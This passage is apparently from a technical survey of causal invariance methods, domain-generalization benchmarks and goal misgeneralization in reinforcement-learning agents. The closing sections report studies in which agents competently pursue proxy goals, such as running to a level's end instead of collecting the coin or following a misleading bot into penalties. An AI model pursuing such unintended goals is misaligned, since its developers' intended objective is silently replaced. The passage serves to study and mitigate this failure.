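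Another experiment added actors' names to film reviews, usually "Morgan Freeman" to positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" to negative ones. Adding the misleading name to test reviews reduced ERM's accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4%. With a penalty weight of 100, IRM's accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%, but its accuracy over all the test conditions was 3.5 points lower than ERM's. With a weight of 10, IRM's overall accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's, but a misleading name still lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points. The drop at a weight of 100 somewhat understates the names' effect, because opposite effects in positive and negative reviews partly cancelled out.

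These experiments suit IRM unusually well. A linear classifier with 768 inputs cannot memorize tens of thousands of texts, so the penalty remains effective. The experiments also have roughly one unstable feature for two environments, which favours IRM under Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that IRM may behave differently if the whole language model is trained. They also cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM helped when the environments were built to differ in a known bias, but helped little when they were different genres of text.

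### A real optical experiment

Until recently, researchers had tested methods for recovering hidden causal variables mostly on synthetic data that met the methods' assumptions. Gamella and colleagues tested three such methods on a physical device called a light tunnel, a long chamber with a light source at one end, two rotating polarizing filters, a camera and several sensors. The experimenters control five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the two polarizers. These inputs are the hidden variables that a method must recover from the images and sensor readings.

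The physics is simple. The light that reaches the camera is proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is a small constant for light that leaks through. Most of the light passes when the polarizers are aligned, about half of that when they are 45 degrees apart, and very little at 90 degrees. The formula depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polarizers' frames form a halo at the edge of the picture, which reveals each angle separately. A network trained with the correct answers could reliably work out all five inputs from new images, so the images do contain the information.

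A computer chose the inputs using a causal model that satisfied each method's assumptions. The experiment therefore tests assumptions about how hidden variables produce data, not whether real hidden variables follow such causal models. As a control, the team built a simulator that turned the same inputs into noise-free images and sensor readings, so it could repeat each test without the complications of real equipment. The team calls this a synthetic ablation.

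The first method came from Buchholz and colleagues, whose theorem assumes interventions on single variables. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments, five of which had a shift in the mean of one input. Such methods are usually scored by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each recovered variable with a different true one to give the best match, then averages the strength of the correlations. A perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.891 on the simulated images and 0.285 on the real ones. Its causal graphs averaged 2 errors on the simulated images and 7.6 on the real ones. On the real images, five runs from different starting points also gave very different graphs.

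The theorem behind this method assumes that the hidden variables completely determine the image. But in the light tunnel, the lights flicker 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise. The relative strength of the two depends on the polarizers. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise, perhaps because noise makes the interventions hard to detect. This is probably right, although the simulated images may also have been easier in other ways, since a small neural network generated them.

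The second method looks for variables that influence two different instruments. It recovered the three brightness settings from the camera and the light sensors. But it failed to recover the polarizer's angle from the camera and an angle sensor, even though that sensor's reading is almost a copy of the angle. The part of the network that processed images had not learned to extract the angle, although a network of the same design could do so when trained with the correct answers. The results were similar on simulated data.

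The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences and a record of which input the experimenters changed at each step. Its average R², the share of a variable's variation that the recovered variable can predict, was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. A perfect score would be 1.

So two of the three methods failed even without real-world noise. To rule out simple mistakes, Gamella and colleagues reran the methods on synthetic data like that in the original papers, searched widely over training settings, and got help from the developers of the first two methods. They could not rule out that a different architecture or more data would have helped. They also left out a step that the developers of CITRIS had used to select the best model, because it can't be used when the true hidden variables are unknown. Leaving it out may have lowered the score.

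Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped develop the second method, point out in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that R² can be high for a variable that a method has not recovered. For example, if exposure has a variance of 4 and severity is exposure plus noise of variance 1, a representation that contains only exposure has an R² of 0.8 for severity. MCC has a similar weakness. If two hidden variables with equal variance have a correlation of 0.9, each has a correlation of about 0.97 with their sum, so a method could mix them and still score well.

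Yao and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a model to isolate one hidden variable and then mixing two others into its output. The R² for the intended variable fell only from 0.998 to 0.939, but the output became less useful for estimating the effect of a treatment. They propose checking whether each recovered variable still depends on a given true variable once the others are known. These objections weaken claims of success more than reports of failure, because correlations between hidden variables can inflate a score but cannot explain one as low as 0.285.

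### Simulated scenes

CausalVerse, the benchmark from Chen and colleagues, uses simulations instead of real equipment, which allows more variety. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos, generated by graphics and physics software from known causal models. Its 24 scenes include people in rooms, falling and colliding objects, robots handling things and city traffic. The number of hidden variables ranges from three to more than a hundred.

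Chen and colleagues first tested methods without adjusting the scenes to suit them. On three image scenes, which showed a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring and light refracting, the average scores were:

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with the true variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change (uses differences between domains) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
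| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity (assumes few causal links) | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The first row shows that the images contain the information. The high R² values in the next three rows show that those methods kept most of it, but the low MCC values show that they didn't separate it into the true variables. The contrastive and multiview methods are guaranteed to recover only groups of variables, so their low MCC is not strictly a failure. On two video scenes, five other methods all had an MCC of about 0.25 or less.

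Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, report much better results on two CausalVerse video scenes. They trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images or video, and froze it. They then trained a small network to turn its internal representation into candidate hidden variables, using information about time or other conditions. On a scene of falling objects, the best version had an R² of 0.999 and recovered the causal graph without error in all five runs.

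The method did not fully pass this test, because its MCC was only 0.70. Rotating two independent variables by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, mixes them thoroughly and still gives an MCC of 0.71 and an R² of 1. Part of the shortfall from a perfect MCC of 1 may be harmless, since the underlying theorem lets a method stretch each variable's scale unevenly, which lowers the correlation. The graph recovery also relied on the known answers, because Sandilya and colleagues aligned the learned variables with the true ones and used each variable's true number of causes to decide how many links to keep.

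The new training method does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement either. In their experiments, an older method, iVAE, had the same MCC as the new one on the robot scene, 0.68, compared with 0.19 in Chen and colleagues' tests on that scene. Most of the difference probably comes from something else in the set-up, such as the diffusion model's representation or the extra information the methods received.

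Sandilya and colleagues also used recovered variables to predict how a simulated two-legged robot would respond to changes in its commands. The model predicted the direction of the response correctly but underestimated how large it would be at first. The commands were within the range of the training data, so the experiment did not test the model off-distribution.

Several other papers use the light tunnel for different tasks. *CDFM* (2026) describes a pretrained model that infers causal graphs and does well on light-tunnel data. The model takes already measured variables as input, so it does not have to discover them in images. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) use the tunnel to study prediction across environments.

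### How closely the data match the assumptions

Methods do much better when the experimenter builds the data to fit them. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports recovering a hidden causal graph exactly from 10,000 simple pictures of balls. The pictures had four hidden binary variables, such as whether a ball was present. This confirms that the method can work, but these were the kind of discrete variables it was designed for.

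CausalVerse allows a more direct comparison because researchers can regenerate its scenes under different conditions. The sufficient-change method needs at least 2n + 1 domains, where n is the number of hidden variables whose distribution differs between domains. With three such variables it needs seven domains, but the original data had only four. When Chen and colleagues regenerated the spring scene with enough domains, the method's MCC clearly improved. In the scenes with people, using one room instead of four made the method slightly worse, but giving it incorrect room labels reduced its R² to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. A network trained with the true variables remained accurate in both cases.

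Meeting the assumptions is still not enough. In the light tunnel, the multiview method failed with the angle sensors, where one of its assumptions held, but succeeded with the light sensors, where different brightness settings can produce similar readings, which breaks that assumption. The choice of training task also matters. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CausalVerse by keeping the causal constraint fixed and changing only what else the network had to do, such as reconstructing an image, filling in hidden parts of it or matching two altered versions of it. The MCC ranged from 0.38 to 0.62 on images of a ball on a slope, and from 0.08 to 0.36 on videos of robots. Matching worked best in both settings, but Li and colleagues have no theory that would have predicted this.

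## Benchmarks on natural changes of environment

When a classifier moves from one hospital to another, no experimenter controls what changes, and the changes may not fit any theorem's assumptions. Researchers study such moves in domain generalization, which means training on data from several environments and predicting in a new one. Their benchmarks mostly use data that differ for natural reasons, and invariance methods have rarely done much better on them than ordinary training.

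### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalization, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared ERM with eight of these methods under equal conditions. One of the eight was IRM, from a paper that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had co-written a year earlier. Their software, DomainBed, included seven image datasets. Two were altered versions of MNIST digits, and the other five included PACS, which contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the wildlife-camera pictures from Beery and colleagues' study.

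For each dataset, they held out one environment at a time and trained on the rest. They tuned each method by trying 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. They ran the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy in the held-out environments, in percent, for three ways of choosing among the 20 models.

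| Data used to choose the model | ERM | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2 against ERM's 58.5. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ERM.

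Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 2 points on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. They suspect the gains came from a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Augmentation can remove a spurious feature without any invariance penalty. Turning some training pictures grey, for example, makes colour less useful to a network. They also say that other methods might gain from the same improvements, so the result does not refute earlier work. It did show that new methods need to be compared with a strong baseline, which some later papers still lacked. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) found invariance papers that claimed better generalization without comparing their methods with typical domain-generalization methods.

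### Choosing a model without the test environment

Every method has settings to choose, and only data from the missing environment would show which choice is best. On held-out examples from Colored MNIST's usual two training environments, the colour rule is about ten points more accurate than the shape rule, so validation would select the colour rule even if the search had produced a perfect invariant model. In effect, this procedure applies ERM to the settings, even though the penalty is meant to keep the weights away from ERM's solution. IRM's average accuracy on the dataset was 51.8% with models chosen this way, compared with 70.2% when test data guided the choice.

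Leaving out one training environment at a time seems closer to the real task, but it works only if the training environments differ from one another in the way the test environment differs from them. If colour predicts the label in the same direction in both training environments, a model that follows colour will also score well on the one left out. Choosing settings with test data avoids this problem, but requires labelled examples from an environment that is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark. They conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings, and that any rule for doing so relies on an untestable assumption about the new environment.

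A hospital may be able to label a few of its own cases before it uses a model. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* calculates how much this helps in linear regression. Suppose one candidate model for skin cancer uses only causes, such as sun exposure, and another also uses a symptom whose link to the disease may have changed. If their errors in the new hospital differ by Δ, a carefully designed procedure needs on the order of 1/Δ labelled cases to pick the better one, given enough data from the old hospitals and limited change in the inputs. Simple cross-validation may need 1/Δ². For a difference of 0.01, that is roughly 100 cases against 10,000, ignoring constants. No procedure can reliably pick the better model with far fewer than 1/Δ cases. Large changes between hospitals tend to produce large differences in error, so the choice tends to need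 the fewest labelled cases when causal knowledge is most useful.

### WILDS and MMDG-Bench

Later benchmarks used more practical tasks. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2020, includes satellite images from different regions and years and tissue samples from different hospitals. It provides separate validation environments for choosing models. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) tested this arrangement on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue. The task is to detect tumours, with three hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing. Across training runs, accuracy at the validation hospital had essentially no correlation with accuracy at the test hospital, so performance in one new environment can be a poor guide to performance in another.

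In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) present MMDG-Bench, a more recent benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks, using ERM and eight specialized methods. The last column of the table is for a network trained on data from the target environment.

| Task | ERM | Best method | Trained on the target |
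|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of recorded speakers | 65.63 | 66.60 | 75.22 |
| Faults in motors under new operating conditions | 69.90 | 78.23 | 99.87 |
| Activities in a new kitchen (video and sound) | 59.78 | 64.87 | 71.05 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.93 | 70.95 | 92.81 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal. This is fair for sentiment, but the gain of more than 8 points on motor faults is substantial. It is hard to know which method to use, though, because the one that did best in the kitchens did worst on the motors, where it scored slightly below ERM. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results also overstates the gains. On the motors, even the best method made more than 20 errors per 100 cases that a network trained on the target did not make.

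These results provide little evidence about causal invariance, because none of the methods is IRM or REx and most have other aims, such as stopping one kind of input from dominating the rest. The closest method is JAT, which trains features so that a second network cannot identify the environment from them. It beat ERM by 0.5 points on sentiment, 1.0 on motor faults and 3.2 on the kitchen data. But JAT also pushes the features to have the same distribution in every environment, which IRM does not require.

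### Causal features against all features

Tables, unlike photographs, have columns that experts can sort into causes and effects of the outcome being predicted. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In the diabetes task, for example, the environments were groups of people of different races. Nastl and Hardt classed education, sex and past smoking as causes of diabetes, and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity and diet as arguably causal, because diabetes also affects weight and eating habits. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of columns.

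In all 16 tasks, models that used every column had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, within statistical error. Their accuracy also fell no further than that of the causal models in the new environment. In the five tasks with known effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal columns improved accuracy in the new environment. IRM, REx and three related methods need at least two training environments, which only eight tasks had. In those tasks, they never improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal columns.

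The causal lists were sometimes too short to test invariance fairly. Nastl and Hardt classed only five of 7,491 columns as causal for predicting deaths in hospital. In seven tasks, models restricted to the causal columns mostly predicted the most common label, so if they were stable, it was only because they had learned almost nothing. Results from the arguably causal lists partly address this objection. The list for hospital deaths had 1,445 columns, and models that used the arguably causal lists still did no better than models that used every column.

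In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the supposedly causal columns were often unstable. They examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. In the income task, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relation to income changed a great deal between environments, while that of many non-causal columns stayed the same. Either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured factors were interfering.

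Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation. In a simplified version, Y = x + s·r + noise, where x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, and s is 1 in training. A model that uses both inputs has a mean squared error of 1, and a model that uses only x has an error of 2. If s changes to −1, the first model's error rises to 5 and the second's stays at 2. They call x causal and r non-causal, but Y depends directly on both, so the simulation compares a stable input with an unstable one. The result supports their general point, but it does not give developers a way to choose columns in advance, because only data from the new environment can show which relations have changed there.

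Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, which are unmeasured factors that influence both the inputs and the target. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but environments with a higher average X have a lower average Y, so a line through the pooled data slopes downwards. ERM learned this downward slope, and IRM and V-REx made much the same mistake. A model that also received summary statistics for each environment, such as the average of X, learned the upward slope. Good predictions in this simulation depend on information about the environment, which invariance methods are designed to discard. The theorems assume that there are no such confounders, so this result does not contradict them, but it suggests that the assumption is unrealistic for much social and medical data.

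Causal relations can also vary between environments. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. They also offer a simple reason why using all the features often works. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, and people with the same recorded features have the same chance of each outcome everywhere, then the best predictor in one environment is the best in all of them. A flexible model trained on all the features can come close to that predictor, and removing features can only make its predictions worse.

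### A compromise used in intensive care

Methods that require strict invariance discard a symptom even if it changes only slightly between hospitals. Anchor regression, a method for linear models, reduces the symptom's weight instead. It splits a model's squared error into a part that varies within environments and a part that comes from each environment's average error, then multiplies the second part by a number γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression, and a very large γ pushes the average error in every environment towards zero.

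Take the toxin model with all the noise at variance 1. One training hospital's instrument reads the symptom 1 unit too high and another's reads it 1 unit too low. Ordinary regression gives the symptom a weight of 1/3, and anchor regression with γ = 8 gives it 0.1. Their mean squared errors in a third hospital depend on how far off its instrument is:

| Error in the symptom reading | γ = 1 | γ = 8 | X₁ alone |
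|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2.8 units | 1.43 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 units | 3.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

In a linear model like this one, anchor regression has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √γ times as large as those seen in training, which is about 2.8 times for γ = 8. Choosing γ therefore means guessing how much larger the shift at the next hospital will be, because the training data cannot determine it.

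Intensive care is a natural use for anchor regression, since hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and record-keeping. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies the method to harmonized records from nine databases and extends it to boosted decision trees, a standard nonlinear method for tabular data. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that uses only the direct causes of an outcome. A version that used all the variables did even better, which supports keeping more than the causes, and it beat IRM and V-REx in most comparisons.

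Stricter methods may help where a hospital's decisions create the correlation. Nastl and Hardt point to research on predicting deaths from pneumonia caught outside hospital. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that learned to treat asthma as protective would be dangerous if used to decide who should be admitted.

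### Why ERM is hard to beat

One likely reason is that relying on shortcuts does little harm in most of these benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how images look but probably carries no information about the label. A sketch is no more likely to show a dog than a photograph is, so a network gains nothing by using style to predict the animal. It may still fail on sketches because they look unfamiliar. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls this diversity shift and distinguishes it from correlation shift, where the link between a feature and the label changes. IRM was designed for correlation shift. Some benchmarks contain a spurious correlation but never reverse it. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of satellite images in WILDS. The mix of labels differs between Africa and other regions, but the main difference between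 the training and test images is that the test images are several years newer.

One way to check whether a benchmark penalises shortcuts is to compare models' accuracy in the training and test environments. If a shortcut is harmful, models that exploit it more should do better in training environments and worse in the test environment, as models that rely on colour do on Colored MNIST. On many benchmarks, however, models that are more accurate in training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a change of environment reveals reliance on spurious features, and showed that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had the pattern, so ERM's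 success on those datasets is weak evidence that it avoids shortcuts.

An average can also hide harm to part of a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of images on which models that were more accurate in training environments did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will probably find some images by chance, so the more convincing evidence is the size of the groups and the recognizable features their images shared.

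Harmless shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because invariance methods also struggle when shortcuts do harm. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested methods on clinical data with artificially added spurious correlations that were reversed in the test environment. Domain-generalization methods beat ERM significantly only when the added correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

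Too few environments could account for some of this. PACS has four environments, which leaves three for training, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem requires more environments than unstable features. How the environments differ also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a test with coloured digits in which the link between colour and label was reversed in one environment. Adding another environment with the usual link left the worst-case accuracy far from the median, while adding one with the reversed link brought the two much closer.

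A shortage of environments would explain why IRM fails to improve on ERM, but not why it sometimes does much worse. On DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, IRM scored 35.7% against ERM's 41.2% when training environments guided the choice of model. In experiments by Reddy and colleagues, a plain network was 83.7% accurate in training environments and 80.9% accurate in new ones, while IRM scored 67.7% and 65.5%. An invariant predictor should lose some accuracy in training environments but gain some in new ones, whereas IRM lost at least 15 points in both. Either the penalty kept training from finding a good solution or the invariant features were barely informative, and these figures fit both explanations.

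ERM may also have learned good enough features. Galstyan and colleagues tested this on the tissue images. They froze a network pretrained on unlabelled general photographs and trained only its last layer to detect tumours. With ERM, the error rate at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. With IRM on the same frozen features, it was 8.1%. They estimated that the best possible last layer would have an error rate of about 6.2%, which would leave little for any invariance method to gain. The estimate is rough, because one version of ERM did better than the supposed limit on the validation hospital. The two networks also had different architectures, so pretraining may not explain all of the drop from 28.7%.

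In the networks that Galstyan and colleagues trained from scratch, features became more alike across hospitals during training but less useful at the test hospital. Making features more alike can evidently remove information that is needed in a new environment.

Some papers do report gains with causally motivated methods. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report favourable results on DomainBed in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*. Their method separates features of the object from those of its style, and randomly alters the style during training. This alteration is a kind of augmentation and could itself raise the score, so a better overall score does not by itself show that the causal part of the method was responsible.

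### When the unseen environment was in the pretraining data

A benchmark can test behaviour in new environments only if the model was not already trained on them. It was already doubtful that DomainBed met this condition, because its larger networks started from weights trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and using several test environments instead of one. The problem is worse for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions from the web, because its training data probably included cartoons, sketches and clip art of most common objects. If CLIP is fine-tuned on photographs and then classifies sketches accurately, the reason may only be that its pretraining included sketches.

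*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The paper scored each dataset by how unfamiliar its images and category names were relative to ImageNet. Performance after fine-tuning fell as this score rose (correlation −0.76), but the correlation was −0.61 for the names alone and only −0.10 for the images alone. The result is therefore better evidence of trouble with new categories than of trouble with familiar objects in new surroundings.

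They also tried to make CLIP forget the images in DomainNet by training it until its internal representations of them resembled those of random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a control model given the same extra training without the forgetting step. On a different set of sketches, based on ImageNet's categories, accuracy fell only from 31.5% to 30.7%. The procedure seems to have damaged recognition of DomainNet's images more than it removed knowledge of sketches, so the resulting model is a poor substitute for one that never saw any sketches. Son and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who retrained CLIP after removing such images from its training data and found that it did worse in new environments.

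Broad pretraining is still useful in practice because it leaves fewer situations off-distribution, but it also changes what an invariance penalty does. Son and colleagues found that forcing CLIP's features to be the same across environments gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because it erased distinctions the model had learned from varied data. They got better results by leaving style information in the features and discouraging only the final classifier from using it.

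## Game-playing agents trained in varied environments

An agent takes many actions in a row, so in a new situation it can keep its skills and apply them all to the wrong goal, whereas a classifier that relies on the wrong feature usually only gives a wrong label. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional game, in an order that changes from game to game. The agent trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent competently followed that bot past every obstacle and repeatedly incurred penalties, although its inputs included its own rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

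The upside-down case is a failure of capability, and the other is goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents. Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour, without assuming that the network represents a goal internally or wants anything.

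### CoinRun and the mazes

Langosco and colleagues produced the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the agent can train on as many different ones as it needs. Training on varied levels made the agents skilful, but it didn't determine whether they learned to get the coin or to go right, because both earned the same reward in every level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end.

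Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels was enough to make the failure much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% later collected coins anywhere in the level. As a control, the team made the coin invisible to the original agent. Its score hardly changed, so it had been collecting coins only when it happened to run into them.

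The 20% result is partly due to inductive bias. In most of those training levels the coin was slightly short of the end, which counts against "run to the end". But the rewards were still compatible with "run to the last fifth of the level and look for a coin there", which the agents did not learn. A little variation in training helped less in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

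The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The two learned different proxies for the coin. The critic gave high values to screens from the end of a level, whether or not they showed a coin. In a version where the agent could walk through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it all 114 times. A developer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have mispredicted its behaviour.

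### What decides between rival goals

In another maze, the reward was always a yellow line. When Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Following colour and following shape had earned the same reward in training, so something other than the reward produced the preference for colour.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second object. They tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. In pairs not used to fit the scores,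 the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the yellow-gem result, so neither preference holds for agents in general.

Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. In Brown and Young's model of this, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal object's features, faster for more salient ones, until their sum reaches a fixed level. If that level is 1 and shape gains value four times as fast as colour, training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" 0.2. If the second goal is a black ring, training changes only "black" and "ring", and the red cross keeps its value of 1. If the second goal is a red ring, it starts with the 0.2 from "red", so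 training adds only 0.64 to "ring" and 0.16 to "red". The red ring is then worth 1 and the red cross 1.16. Given a choice between them, this agent would usually pursue its old goal, and training would not correct this because the second stage contains no red crosses.

The model, which had 57 fitted parameters, predicted the choices of 298 agents better than the alternatives. It also predicted the choices of two-goal agents when fitted only to single-goal agents. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably explains little of the variation. All the agents used the same network design and the same kind of maze, and each training sequence was run with only one random seed. Still, behaviour that the reward does not determine can be partly predictable from observing enough similar agents.

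### Average return and worst-case regret

Developers would usually prefer the reward to settle the question. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse when it can. Their main example is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. The rival goal is to reach the corner. They classify levels, meaning particular layouts of the maze, as follows:

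- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the rival goal is also optimal for the intended one.
- A level is **C-distinguishing** if some policy that is optimal for the rival goal earns less than the best possible intended return by more than C.

Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, while most other levels are distinguishing. If training contains only non-distinguishing levels, it has a one-sided form of the goal-environment ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues define.

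Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training maximizes average return only to within some margin ε. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, training may produce a policy that is optimal for the rival goal in deployment and falls short of the best intended return there by more than βC. This is possible because a policy that pursues the rival goal loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment. Like the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem doesn't give the probability of such a failure.

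The second theorem is about a different objective. Minimax-regret training looks for a policy π that minimizes its regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, in the worst level θ:

minimize over π the maximum over θ of [ best return in θ − return of π in θ ].

A level that makes up 1% of training has only 1% of the weight in an average, but it can determine the maximum regret by itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable maximum regret is also within ε of the best average return on every mixture of levels. They assume the agent can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and the lowest maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mixture.

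The converse also holds: a policy that comes within ε of the best return on every mixture must be within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. The guarantee is therefore close to a definition of generalization over a given set of levels. The hard part is finding the worst level and measuring regret in it. A small error in finding the worst level weakens the guarantee only in proportion.

Hidden information is a bigger problem for the minimax objective. Suppose one level has two closed boxes, the cheese is in one of them, and the mouse can open only one. No policy can keep its regret below 0.5 for both possible positions. The objective then doesn't reward the mouse for reducing its regret below 0.5 in other mazes, including those where the cheese is in plain view.

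Training on the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, does not work. Some mazes have walls that cut off the cheese, so every policy gets zero return on them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this objective with the cheese normally in the corner, these unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the stored training levels in most runs, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels. The agents did not learn to handle even ordinary levels.

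### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze adapted from earlier experiments. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

| World | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
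| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key each | Collect keys as well | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that tries to collect every key wastes time.

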